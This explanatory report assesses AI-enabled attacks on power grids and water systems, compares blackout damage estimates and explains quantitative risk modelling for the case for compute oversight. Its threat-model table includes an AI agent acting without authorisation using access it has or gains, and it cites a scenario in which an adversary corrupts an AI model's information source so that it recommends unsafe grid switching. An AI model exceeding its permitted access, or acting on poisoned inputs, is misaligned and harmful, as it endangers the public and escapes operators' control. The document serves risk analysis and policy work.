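# AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure and the case for overseeing data centres and compute

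## How power and water systems are controlled, and what AI compute is

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger life, the economy or national security, such as power, water, health care and telecoms. Computers run most of it, and hackers have already used those computers to cut off electricity. Some researchers, officials and campaigners argue that artificial intelligence could make such attacks easier or much larger, or could cause outages without a human attacker. Some of them conclude that governments should oversee the data centres where developers train and run AI models, and perhaps have the power to shut them down. Whether AI could cause a large outage depends a good deal on how power grids and water systems fail and recover. Control over data centres might prevent one, depending on how much computing power an attack needs and where the attacker gets it.

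### Keeping a grid in balance

Batteries on a power grid store a growing but still small share of the electricity customers use, so generators have to produce most of it at the moment of use. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the 2004 official inquiry into a huge North American outage, puts this constraint at the centre of its account of how grids work.

A grid's frequency shows whether supply and demand match. The large turbines on a grid turn in step, and the frequency is normally 60 cycles per second (hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than generators supply, the turbines slow and the frequency falls. When customers draw less, both rise. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), an explainer from the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, compares frequency to the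 water level in a utility's storage tank, which drops when the pumps can't keep up with customers' use.

Grids lose a generator somewhere every day, and several layers of response deal with it. The first is inertia, in which heavy spinning rotors give up some of their energy of motion and slow the fall in frequency for up to about twelve seconds. Solar panels and batteries connect through electronics and have no such rotor, though software can imitate the effect with varying success. Within the first minute, governors respond like the cruise control in a car, feeding turbines more steam or water when they slow. A typical setting, known as 5 per cent droop, calls for a generator's full output if frequency falls by 5 per cent (3 hertz on a 60-hertz grid) and proportionally less for a smaller fall. A drop of 0.06 hertz therefore adds about 2 per cent of the generator's capacity, provided it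 has that much to spare.

Governors stop the fall in frequency but don't return it to normal. A central control program restores it over the next one to ten minutes, collecting readings from across the network every few seconds and sending generators new targets. Operators then start more plants to rebuild the reserves, which can take hours. If these measures aren't enough, automatic switches cut off blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid, a last resort called load shedding.

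The fastest of these responses need no message from a control centre. An intruder in the control centre could interfere with the central program or mislead the operators, but that alone would not affect inertia or the governors.

Operators also have to control voltage, which differs from place to place, unlike frequency. They do this mainly by adjusting reactive power, the part of the power flow in an alternating-current network that moves back and forth and delivers no net energy. Too little reactive power in an area lowers the voltage there, and too much raises it. Operators also keep enough spare capacity in the network to survive the loss of any single line or power station, a rule known as N-1, so large blackouts start when several things go wrong together.

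### How a local fault becomes a cascading blackout

A protective relay measures current and voltage on a line or generator and opens a circuit breaker when the readings suggest a fault; engineers say the line "trips". Relays protect the equipment from damage and can act in under a tenth of a second. A common type divides voltage by current. A short circuit lowers voltage and raises current, so a low ratio normally means a fault. But a badly overloaded line in an area of sagging voltage also produces a low ratio.

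Power divides among all available paths according to their electrical resistance, so operators cannot route it the way a telephone company routes calls. When one line trips, its load shifts immediately to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and trip too. An outage that spreads this way is called a cascading blackout.

On 14 August 2003, power lines in northeast Ohio began to fail at 15:05, after a utility had neglected the trees beneath them. The failures stayed local for an hour. At 16:05:57 a major line tripped without a fault because its relay registered a heavy overload as a distant short circuit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the relay had operated exactly as designed. Within seven minutes the blackout had spread across much of the northeastern United States and into Canada, taking more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants offline. The task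 force's earlier report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003), estimated that about 50 million people were affected.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, human operators cannot stop a cascade once it is moving, but it often ends without their help. Swings in voltage and current weaken with distance, and dense high-voltage networks absorb them. Areas that separate from the failing region survive if their own generation matches demand, or if load shedding cuts demand to match, which is how most of New England kept its power. The investigators' modelling indicated that automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage, which the utility in northeast Ohio had not installed, might have prevented the overloads that spread the cascade.

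Load shedding cannot prevent every blackout. It worked in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, but both countries still lost power because voltage rose too high. This was the first blackout of its kind in Europe, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Generators totalling 355 megawatts tripped in the province of Granada at 12:32:57, and about 1,650 megawatts more followed within twenty seconds. Some of the lost generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed voltage higher and tripped others. Cutting off customers did not help, since lightly loaded lines raise voltage further. The whole Iberian system was down by 12:33:24, less than half a minute after the first trip, according to ENTSO-E's first chronology (2025).

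The expert panel that investigated found no single cause. The factors it listed included a narrow margin between the highest permitted voltage in Spain and the level at which generators disconnect, renewable plants that were not set to respond to voltage, and equipment that operators had to switch by hand. Like the trees in Ohio, these weaknesses existed before the disturbance. An attacker could therefore black out a region with a modest disturbance when the grid is already in a poor state, but on most days the same disturbance would have no more effect than the routine loss of a generator.

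### Why restoring power takes hours or weeks

Most power stations need outside electricity to start. After a total grid collapse, operators depend on neighbouring grids and on the few plants, often hydroelectric, that can start without outside power, which is called a black start. Each of these plants powers a small, separate part of the network, known as an island. Operators reconnect customers block by block, keeping supply and demand balanced within each island, and join the islands once they are synchronised.

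Spain had a live line to France eleven minutes after the collapse and one to Morocco twenty minutes after that. Portugal waited longer, as its two black-start plants succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. A line from Spain then sped up restoration. According to ENTSO-E, Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00, roughly twelve and fifteen and a half hours after the blackout. In 2003, some parts of the United States went two days without power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts, in which areas take turns without supply, for more than a week.

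In all these cases the relays had done their main job and the heavy equipment was mostly intact. If heavy equipment is damaged, the usual concern is large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. They raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again near customers, and they are close to one-off products. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a presentation from the US Department of Energy, says that an average of about 1.3 units are made per design, that the largest weigh around 400 tons, and that few American factories can make them. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect generators to the grid. One broker the magazine interviewed denies that there is a shortage and says he can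 deliver in 12 to 14 months once the buyer has approved the drawings.

Utilities keep some spare transformers and can often route power around a missing one, so losing a single transformer rarely causes a long outage. Losing many at once might, and the more severe blackout scenarios depend on that kind of lasting damage.

### Office networks, control networks and old equipment

Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, billing and customer records. Operational technology (OT) runs physical equipment. An industrial control system is the OT that monitors and controls a plant or network, such as a substation or a waterworks.

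In a water works, sensors report the level in a tank, the pressure in a main or the chlorine in treated water. A small, rugged computer called a programmable logic controller compares the reading with a target and starts a pump or adjusts a valve. Staff watch the process on screens in a control room and can change the targets. A water system tolerates faults much better than a power grid does, because tanks commonly hold hours of supply, staff can often work pumps and valves by hand, and a failure in one town's system seldom spreads to the next. But badly treated water can hurt people without any visible outage, and a long blackout can cause a water shortage because pumps need electricity.

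In a well-designed utility, the office network connects to the internet, and a firewall and a buffer zone separate it from the control network. The control network contains the operators' screens and servers, which connect to the controllers that run the pumps and breakers. An outside intruder normally has to break into the office network, cross into the control network, and then understand the process well enough to cause a physical effect. Many plants also have separate safety systems that shut the process down when a reading passes a dangerous limit.

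Early OT was isolated and ran on specialised hardware, but newer systems use standard internet technology and allow remote access, according to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards agency. OT commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for office computers, so a plant may depend on an operating system that its maker no longer fixes. Some devices lack the memory for encryption or have no password protection.

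Even when a patch exists, installing it in a plant is slow. An office can patch a machine overnight and restart it, but in a plant both the vendor and the owner have to test the patch first, because a controller that pauses at the wrong moment can spoil a process or endanger people. The owner also has to plan the stoppage days or weeks ahead. Known flaws can therefore stay unpatched for a long time. If AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, OT owners will probably find it harder to keep up than office IT departments will. Differences between plants also hinder attackers. Many plants use proprietary protocols and custom programs, so what an attacker learns about one site applies only partly to the next.

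### Threat models and the main scenarios

A threat model describes who could cause a harm (the actor), how they could do it (the route), what stands in their way (the obstacle) and how bad the result would be (the harm). The risk is roughly the chance that the actor tries, times the chance that the attempt gets past the obstacles, times the size of the harm, so a small value for any of the three lowers the risk. In public debate about AI and power grids, people often concentrate on a frightening harm and say little about the obstacles.

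Five scenarios recur in the debate.

| Scenario | Actor | Route | Main obstacles | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attack | A military or intelligence service that uses AI to work faster or on more targets | Intrusion into control networks, often prepared long in advance | Detailed knowledge of each site; defenders; fear of retaliation | Regional outage, possibly with damaged equipment |
| Criminal or terrorist attack with AI help | A group that lacks the skills today | The same networks, or smaller and less protected utilities | Expertise and money; restrictions on AI models | Mostly local outages, more if AI supplies the missing skill |
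| Agent acting without orders | An AI system that pursues a task or goal in ways nobody authorised | Access that it has for other work, or gains by itself | Monitoring; limits on access | Uncertain, from a small accident to serious disruption |
| Faulty AI installed by an operator | None needed | Bad advice or a wrong automatic command in the control room | Human approval; protective relays | Wrong switching or planning, and perhaps a wider outage |
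| Data centres disturbing the grid | None needed | Very large electrical loads that change suddenly | Connection rules; reserves; load shedding | Swings in frequency or voltage, at worst a cascade |

The two scenarios with human attackers require an estimate of uplift, which is how much AI increases an attacker's speed, scale or chance of success. AI mainly helps attackers find a route and get past the obstacles. It has much less effect on the harm, which depends on the state of the grid that day and the stock of spare transformers.

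A single incident can fit several rows of the table. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a hypothetical grid company that uses an AI assistant to help diagnose incidents. An adversary corrupts a source of information that the assistant uses. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator, short of time, accepts it, which strains neighbouring systems. This scenario requires an attacker, a faulty tool and a human who trusts the tool too much. For now, few control rooms rely on AI that heavily. *AI for the Grid*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an international survey in which 23 per cent of grid operators used AI in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators preferred to keep the software in an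 advisory role.

### Training and inference

Compute is the computing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A large language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers as the model processes an enormous amount of text and other data. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions or perform tasks, during which the parameters stay fixed.

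Training a model takes far more computation than using it to produce one answer. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) processed. Training takes about six, because the software also has to work out how to change each parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and producing an answer of T tokens takes about 2NT. The ratio is 3D/T, regardless of the model's size. With 10 trillion tokens of training data and an answer of 1,000 tokens, one training run uses as much computation as 30 billion answers. An AI agent working on a long job might process 100 million tokens, and the training run would still use as much computation as about 300,000 such jobs.

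Training a model takes more compute than using it once, but a popular model answers so many people that its total inference compute can exceed its training compute over its lifetime. Training and inference are also no longer fully separate, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt large numbers of tasks, and generating those attempts is inference.

Training and inference need different facilities. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, uses tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. The chips exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one large data centre or in a few with very fast links. This makes a frontier training run conspicuous, which is a large part of why regulators are interested in compute. Inference can happen almost anywhere. Many large models can each run on a single server with several chips, and a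 good desktop computer can run a small model. Providers spread copies across data centres in many countries. An attacker who only wants to use a finished model can rent a few servers or, with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run it on their own hardware.

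## What a catastrophic grid attack would require

An attacker could cheaply rent the computing power to run an AI model, but causing a national disaster through the power grid would also require breaching the defences of many plants and substations. Three studies of the US grid estimate how many. The earliest, *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, predates today's AI. Byron Tomes's *Electric Grid Cyberattack* (2024) criticises the Lloyd's scenario and considers what AI would add to it. The most recent is Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. All three put the number of targets somewhere between dozens and hundreds. They differ more on how long the power would stay off, which heavily affects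 the size of the damage.

### The Lloyd's scenario: fifty damaged generators

In the Lloyd's scenario, an unidentified group hires hackers to plant malicious software in power station control rooms in the north-eastern United States. The software stays hidden for months, then damages 50 generators in quick succession one day in July. The sudden loss of generation sets off a cascading blackout that leaves 93 million people without power across 15 states and Washington DC. Power returns to about half the area within three days, but other parts wait for weeks, mainly because utilities are afraid to reconnect their generators until they know what damaged the others.

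The Cambridge team worked out three versions.

| Version | Generators damaged | Time until 90% of supply is back | Average time without power | Direct losses | Lost US output over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 50 | 2 weeks | 3.78 days | $60.9 billion | $243 billion |
| S2 | 50 | 3 weeks | 8.08 days | $130.2 billion | $544 billion |
| X1 | 100 | 4 weeks | 13.83 days | $222.8 billion | $1,024 billion |

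Writers who cite the study quote anything from tens of billions of dollars to a trillion, depending on the row and column they pick. The direct losses are what businesses, households and public bodies lose while the power is off. The last column comes from a model of the whole economy. For S1 the team assumed that the affected regions, with 29.5 per cent of the US population, lose half their consumption and labour productivity for 3.78 days. That works out at 0.61 per cent of national activity in one quarter, or roughly $27 billion at the time. Most of the $243 billion must therefore come from what the team assumed would follow, including disrupted trade, slow recovery and a 5 per cent fall in confidence. Those assumptions may be reasonable, but the direct losses are the safer figure because nobody has seen a blackout of this kind to check the assumptions against.

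Lloyd's also describes the scenario as falling within the 1-in-200-year benchmark that insurers must be able to survive. The team sized the three versions to match the losses of generating capacity that accidents or bad weather might cause once in 50, 100 and 200 years, extrapolating from US outage records that covered only 2002 to 2014. It did not estimate how often an attacker would cause such a loss, so the benchmark is not the yearly chance of such a cyberattack. It called the scenario "improbable but not impossible".

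An annex on the difficulties attackers would face is much less alarming than the headline figures. To black out the scenario's two grid regions, they have to remove about 18,000 megawatts at peak demand, just over 9 per cent of what customers are drawing. The attackers get into more than 100 sites, but protective relays stop them at 57 per cent of the control rooms. The damage also has to happen almost all at once, because after two or three incidents operators would take other generators safely offline and look for the cause. Lloyd's put the cost to the attackers at several million dollars. It thought that criminal gangs had easier ways to make money, that activists lacked the organisation, and that hostile states had the resources but also strong reasons to hold back.

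In 2017, however, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, rated the chance that security measures would stop a determined and capable adversary as low. It noted that the attackers in the Lloyd's scenario needed to succeed against only a tenth of the generators they targeted. CFR may well be right about any one utility, but succeeding at fifty generators within minutes of each other, after months undetected at all of them, is much harder.

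### Whether the power would stay off for weeks

Tomes wrote the 2024 analysis during a two-week research sprint and calls its conclusions tentative. Its main objection is that if attackers had destroyed a tenth of the generators, operators should be able to restore about 90 per cent of service within a day and then more from reserves. Among undamaged plants that relays have disconnected, large steam plants take 18 to 24 hours to restart, while most gas plants and renewables, which make up around 60 per cent of US capacity, restart much faster.

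Past blackouts mostly support this. Nearly all customers had power again within two days of the 2003 blackout in North America, and Spain and Portugal restored power in less than sixteen hours in 2025. But operators in both cases had no wrecked machines to replace, and no reason to think an intruder in their control systems was waiting to wreck more.

Tomes thinks the point about recovery "dramatically undercuts" the Lloyd's damage estimate, and it does lower the figure. Suppose that in version S2 everyone loses power for a full day, 90 per cent of customers then get it back, and the rest go without for the full three weeks. The average person would be without power for 3 days instead of 8.08, and direct losses would fall from $130 billion to about $48 billion. The attack would still be very costly, but it would no longer be in the $100 billion class.

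Some of Tomes's own numbers need correcting. Tomes takes Lloyd's to be claiming a total blackout for three days followed by a half blackout for 18 more, which would average 12 days without power, 50 per cent more than the Lloyd's table gives for S2. Tomes also estimates that keeping half the power off for more than a day would mean damaging 50 to 60 per cent of generating capacity, or some 400 generators, across the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves the eastern two-thirds of the country. But 400 is about 60 per cent of 676, the number of larger generators that Lloyd's counted in just two regions of that grid, so an attack on the whole interconnection would have to damage many more.

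A long outage without that much destruction would have to come from fear, as it partly does in the Lloyd's scenario. Tomes finds it hard to believe that utilities would stay offline for weeks after a single attack, and so considers an attacker who strikes again while operators are restoring supply. Governments might then insist on inspecting every site before anyone reconnects it. In a partial precedent from 2021, criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They didn't touch the systems that run the pipeline, but the company still stopped deliveries for six days because it couldn't be sure how far they had got. It is unclear whether hundreds of utilities would be as cautious while hospitals were running on emergency generators. Tomes considers this the most plausible route to $100 billion of damage, but highly speculative, and puts the yearly chance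 of an attack on that scale at 0.1 to 1 per cent.

That guess assumed AI as capable as it was in late 2024, when the best models Tomes cites solved fewer than 4 per cent of professional-level hacking exercises. It has dated quickly, since another GovAI report, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), describes a dramatic improvement during 2026 in models' ability to turn software flaws into working attacks.

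### From $100 billion to a week without power

GovAI works in the opposite direction from Lloyd's. It starts with an amount of damage, $100 billion, and asks what blackout would produce it. Its answer is one that affects around 100 million people for roughly a week. (Tomes thanks van der Merwe for help with the 2024 analysis, so the two are not fully independent.)

GovAI's estimate of $100 billion in damage from a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people works out to about $6 per person per hour. The US economy produces roughly $10 per resident per hour, so the estimate amounts to losing around 60 per cent of normal output in the blacked-out area, slightly more than the 50 per cent drop that the Cambridge team assumed.

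The Lloyd's figures allow a second check. In version S1, 93 million people lose power for an average of 3.78 days, or 8.4 billion person-hours, at a direct cost of $60.9 billion. That is $7.20 per person-hour, and the other two versions give the same rate. Prices have risen by about 40 per cent since 2015, so the rate is around $10 in today's money. Version S2, the middle Lloyd's scenario, comes to 18 billion person-hours, which is nearly the same size as GovAI's catastrophe.

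Real blackouts give a rougher comparison. The official inquiry into the 2003 blackout quoted estimates that it cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion, or about $7 billion to $18 billion today. If the 50 million people affected were without power for a day on average, that is $6 to $15 per person-hour. GovAI's rate is at the low end of this range, and at $15 an attacker could reach $100 billion in under three days. Lloyd's counts five years of lost output, which gives nearly $29 per person-hour in S1. At that rate, an attacker could reach $100 billion in about a day and a half. None of these rates includes deaths, and a week without heating would probably kill far more people in a hard winter than in spring.

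| Blackout | People | Time without power | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine 2015, cyberattack | About 0.6 million | Up to 6 hours | At most 3.4 million |
| Spain and Portugal 2025 | About 55 million | Up to 12 hours in Portugal, 15.5 in Spain | At most 0.8 billion |
| North America 2003 | About 50 million | Mostly under 2 days | Up to about 2.4 billion |
| GovAI's $100 billion attack | 100 million | A week | 16.8 billion |
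| Lloyd's version S2 | 93 million | 8.08 days on average | 18 billion |

GovAI states that its blackout would be four orders of magnitude (about 10,000 times) more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. The usual comparison is the 2015 attack on Ukraine, which cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A customer is a grid connection, which may serve several people. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) counts the 225,000 as households, or about 560,000 people at 2.5 per household. GovAI's blackout would affect about 180 times as many people. It would last 28 times as long if everyone affected in Ukraine lost power for the full six hours, and 56 times as long if they lost it for three hours on average. Measured in person-hours, it would therefore be 5,000 to 10,000 times larger, so GovAI's claim holds up. Mistaking customers for people would raise the three-hour figure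 to 25,000.

The comparison with accidents is less comforting, because the 2003 blackout reached perhaps a seventh of GovAI's total at most, after overgrown trees and a few unlucky failures. Grids can evidently fail on that scale without an attacker, but there is no precedent for tens of millions of people being without power for a week.

### Two ways to do it, and the obstacle they share

GovAI examines two ways of causing such a blackout. One is to damage the critical grid equipment that generates or carries electricity, so that the power stays off. The other is to trigger a cascading failure and then prevent recovery.

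Physically damaged equipment would be slow to replace or repair. Utilities wait more than two years on average for large transformers, and Lloyd's assumes damaged generators are out of service for at least three and a half months. But software can rarely destroy heavy machinery while its protection is working. In the best-known demonstration of such an attack, a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers ruined a generator by remote command. Tomes notes that they had switched off its protective equipment beforehand, and that the industrial security company Dragos doubts the method would work outside a controlled test. Lloyd's also expected that most generators damaged this way could be repaired.

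A cascading failure requires much less destruction, possibly none, and a small disturbance can start one when the grid is already strained. But grids recover, so to keep the power off, an attacker would have to keep interfering for days while every utility in the region, and probably the military, searched for the intrusion.

GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck on either route, such as a secret or piece of software whose discovery would suddenly make the attack possible. The limit is operational, because attackers would have to combine skills such as breaking into networks, understanding control systems and knowing how the grid behaves, and apply them to dozens or hundreds of targets in a coordinated way. The Lloyd's scenario, with its 70 or more control rooms and months of preparation, fits this well.

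By contrast, Halstead and Righetti found a narrow bottleneck for computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that destroy data. The bottleneck is writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, that works on widely used programs and lets the worm spread without any user doing anything. Once somebody has such an exploit, the rest is comparatively easy, and nobody has to coordinate the worm's spread. In 2017 hackers leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months other attackers had used them in two worms. One of these, NotPetya, did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

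A developer can test whether a model writes such exploits, but it is far harder to test whether the model would help a group run a hundred operations at once for a year without being noticed. A model's failure on any single technical test would be little evidence either way about whether it could give that help.

### Where to set the alarm

AI companies' safety policies commonly name a harm and promise extra precautions once a model could help cause it. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for costly precautions designed around that scenario. For less skilled attackers, it reasons that an AI able to carry them through such a large operation would probably already pose more serious risks in other areas, so the trigger would come too late to be useful.

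The worm report partly supports this. It estimates that worse versions of the 2017 worms could have caused around $100 billion of damage, so a less skilled group with a powerful model could do that much damage by an easier route. But the argument depends on other alarms existing and on companies acting on them. Precautions against worms or biological weapons also might not cover everything that matters for a grid, such as a model's knowledge of industrial control systems.

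GovAI thinks the most capable states may already have the capacity for such an attack, and that outside active conflict the prospect of retaliation or escalation does much to restrain them. It therefore considers it unclear how making the attack easier for these states would affect the risk. That seems right, but the effect would not necessarily be small. Fear of retaliation restrains a state less once a war has begun, and does little to prevent accidental escalation. A state that today could black out one region might, with AI, prepare to black out several and keep that option for a crisis. If AI also made attacks harder to trace, states would have less reason to fear retaliation.

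States may also prefer a smaller attack. In one scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a leading state prepares a blackout of about a million customers, intended to cost billions of dollars without making retaliation certain.

GovAI judges $10 billion attacks to be qualitatively easier than larger ones and suggests that this lower threshold may be more useful for deciding when precautions should start. At $6 per person-hour, $10 billion is 1.7 billion person-hours, or 50 million people without power for about 34 hours, which is roughly the scale of the 2003 blackout. Such an attack might be easier because the attacker would have to start one large cascade when the grid was vulnerable, but would not have to keep the power off afterwards, which is the hardest requirement of the larger attack.

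The lower figure, $10 billion, also has a drawback. Whether a disturbance grows into a blackout that large depends heavily on the state of the grid that day, so the result is weaker evidence of what the attacker, or the attacker's AI, could do. Even a $10 billion blackout would be about a thousand times as large as the Ukrainian attack, measured in person-hours, and *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported in March that the United States had so far avoided any large-scale breach of its grid. Still, one cyberattack, a worm, has already done $10 billion of damage, and none has come close to $100 billion. A threshold that attackers might plausibly reach in the next few years seems more useful than one they would cross only after several other disasters had become possible.

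### Whether AI agents could do the coordinating

If the obstacle is coordination, AI agents might remove it, because they can work on many tasks in parallel, don't tire, and are easy to copy. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of cyberattacks, and frontier AI is removing that limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and foresees automated attacks that hit thousands of systems at once and set off cascading failures. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in an essay that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, which draws on a Financial Times article.

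Much of the work in the Lloyd's scenario is labour of this kind. One defence Lloyd's relied on was that plants use different equipment, so attackers would have to either tailor their work to each site or hope to find a weakness that many sites shared. Tailoring is slow and expensive for people, but AI agents might make it cheap. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* lists the fragmented regulation of the American energy system, which has more than 7,300 power plants, among its weaknesses. Both views can be right, because a fragmented system contains many poorly defended sites, but until now an attacker has needed a lot of people to exploit more than a few of them. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also found in 2019 that regulators had decided which sites must meet the full set of grid security standards without considering a coordinated attack on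 scattered smaller sites. Regulators may have changed this since.

Cheap labour helps less with other parts of the problem. An agent can't tailor an attack to a plant without knowing how the plant works, and utilities and manufacturers keep much of that information private. Tomes expected this to hold back weaker groups more than states, which can buy the equipment and train models on it. Rehearsal is also difficult, since attackers can't practise on the real Eastern Interconnection without revealing their plans, and researchers usually test AI agents on one simulated network at a time.

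An attack gets harder to keep secret as the number of targets grows. Suppose that each site carries a 1 per cent chance, independent of the others, of a discovery that exposes the whole operation. With 100 sites, the attackers would have a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of reaching the day of the attack without being exposed. At 5 per cent per site, that chance would fall below 1 per cent. AI agents could improve the attackers' odds by working faster and so spending less time inside each network. But they could also worsen those odds, because copies of one model tend to behave alike, and a defender who recognises one copy knows what to look for elsewhere. Much would depend on whether utilities tell each other what they find. In the Lloyd's scenario, several power companies notice something odd, clean their machines and keep quiet to protect their reputations, and the attack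 goes ahead.

Agents would therefore probably reduce the obstacle GovAI identified without removing it. They would most help groups that already know something about grids and lack only staff. Those groups would be able to cause a regional blackout well before they could cause a week-long national one. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, thinks the attention AI leaders give to catastrophic scenarios distracts from the attacks that states and criminals are already carrying out with AI's help. He told the Financial Times that the danger is not as bad as people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise.

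## Expert judgement and numerical estimates of the risk

Tomes's figure of 0.1 to 1 per cent a year for a $100 billion grid attack is one person's guess, and another careful person could reach a very different one. A team led by the research organisation SaferAI has tried to break such guesses into parts that other people can check. Its paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), presents nine models of cyberattacks. The two that concern electricity utilities describe attacks much smaller than the $100 billion scenario.

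### How the team builds an estimate

Each model estimates the expected loss per year, in dollars, by multiplying four quantities: the number of groups that attempt this kind of attack, the number of attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

To estimate the chance of success, the team divides an attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of 14 aims that intruders pursue, such as getting into a network or moving between machines inside it. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the team multiplies the steps' probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step worked. The team publishes one model in full, in which a gang of ten criminals locks a small company's data and demands a ransom. The gang has at least an even chance at every step but only a 6.4 per cent chance of getting through all of them.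 With ten such gangs, 200 attempts each per year and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected loss is about $102 million a year.

These figures are baselines for attackers with no useful AI. The team took them from security companies, government agencies, police and news reports, and a specialist reviewed each model. The data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Even for ordinary cybercrime, estimates of total damage have differed by several orders of magnitude, according to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*. Sabotage of American utilities is much rarer than ransomware. The team's precedents for it include a 2017 campaign of intrusions and a 2022 attack in Ukraine.

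The team then asked how each quantity would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI model that could pass tests from two sets, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither focuses on industrial control systems. The team considered two levels of AI. The first was the best available in autumn 2025, when one model solved 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks it tried and another found 12.5 per cent of the BountyBench flaws. The second was a hypothetical "saturated" level, at which AI would reliably solve the tasks in both sets.

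Nobody has data that connect scores on these tests to success in real attacks, so experts have to estimate the connection. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They gave a best guess for each quantity, the highest and lowest values they found plausible, and their confidence in that range. Then they discussed their answers and estimated again. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of the method, reports that this took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for a single risk model, so the specialists covered only the small-company ransomware model. For the other eight risk models, including both utility models, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the roles of five invented experts. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The uplift estimates in the utility models therefore mostly reflect a language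 model's judgement.

In the last step, a program randomly picks a value for each quantity from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting spread of possible losses reflects how unsure the experts are and how much they disagree.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are made up to show the arithmetic and do not describe any real utility.

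| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the office network | 50% | 60% | × 1.2 |
| Cross into the control network | 40% | 50% | × 1.25 |
| Understand the process well enough to cause an outage | 20% | 30% | × 1.5 |
| Get past protective equipment and operators | 50% | 50% | × 1 |
| **Chance that an attempt succeeds** | 2% | 4.5% | × 2.25 |
| Attempts per year | 2 | 3 | × 1.5 |
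| Damage per success | $500 million | $500 million | × 1 |
| **Expected loss per year** | $20 million | $67.5 million | × 3.4 |

No single change is larger than 50%, but together they more than triple the expected loss. Successful attacks rise from one every 25 years to about one every seven years.

A step that AI doesn't improve limits the overall chance of success. If AI didn't help attackers understand the process, perhaps because the utility keeps the necessary documents private, their chance of success would rise only from 2 to 3 per cent. That chance could not exceed 20 per cent even if AI made every other step certain to succeed.

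That limit applies to each attempt, though, not to the year as a whole. An AI that let attackers make 20 attempts a year instead of two would raise the expected loss tenfold without improving any step. Extra attempts help much less if they all fail for the same reason, such as all the attackers lacking the same piece of knowledge.

### The two utility models

The team classifies attackers on a five-level scale of operational capacity (OC) from RAND, an American research institute. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one to three people with about $10,000, and OC3 is a criminal group of around ten professionals with up to $1 million. OC4, the level used in both utility models, is an operation by one of the world's leading hacking institutions, and the team gives state-linked groups from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples. OC5 covers the top-priority operations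 of the most capable states.

| | Regional utility | Multi-state utility |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | About 500,000 | 7 to 9 million |
| Power lines | About 25,000 km | More than 230,000 km |
| Yearly revenue | $1 billion to $2 billion | $20 billion to $25 billion |
| Defences | Meet the rules on paper, weaker in practice | Stronger but uneven |
| Customers who lose power | Tens of thousands | About 1 million |
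| Intended effect | Outages of hours to days across several counties | Billions of dollars in direct losses |

The intended damage in the larger attack looks high. A million customers is roughly 2.5 million people, and at the $6 per person-hour implied by GovAI's estimate, they would lose about $15 million an hour. Losses would take nearly three days to reach $1 billion and more than five to reach $2 billion. Operators in Ukraine restored power within six hours in 2015, so the attackers would also have to obstruct repairs.

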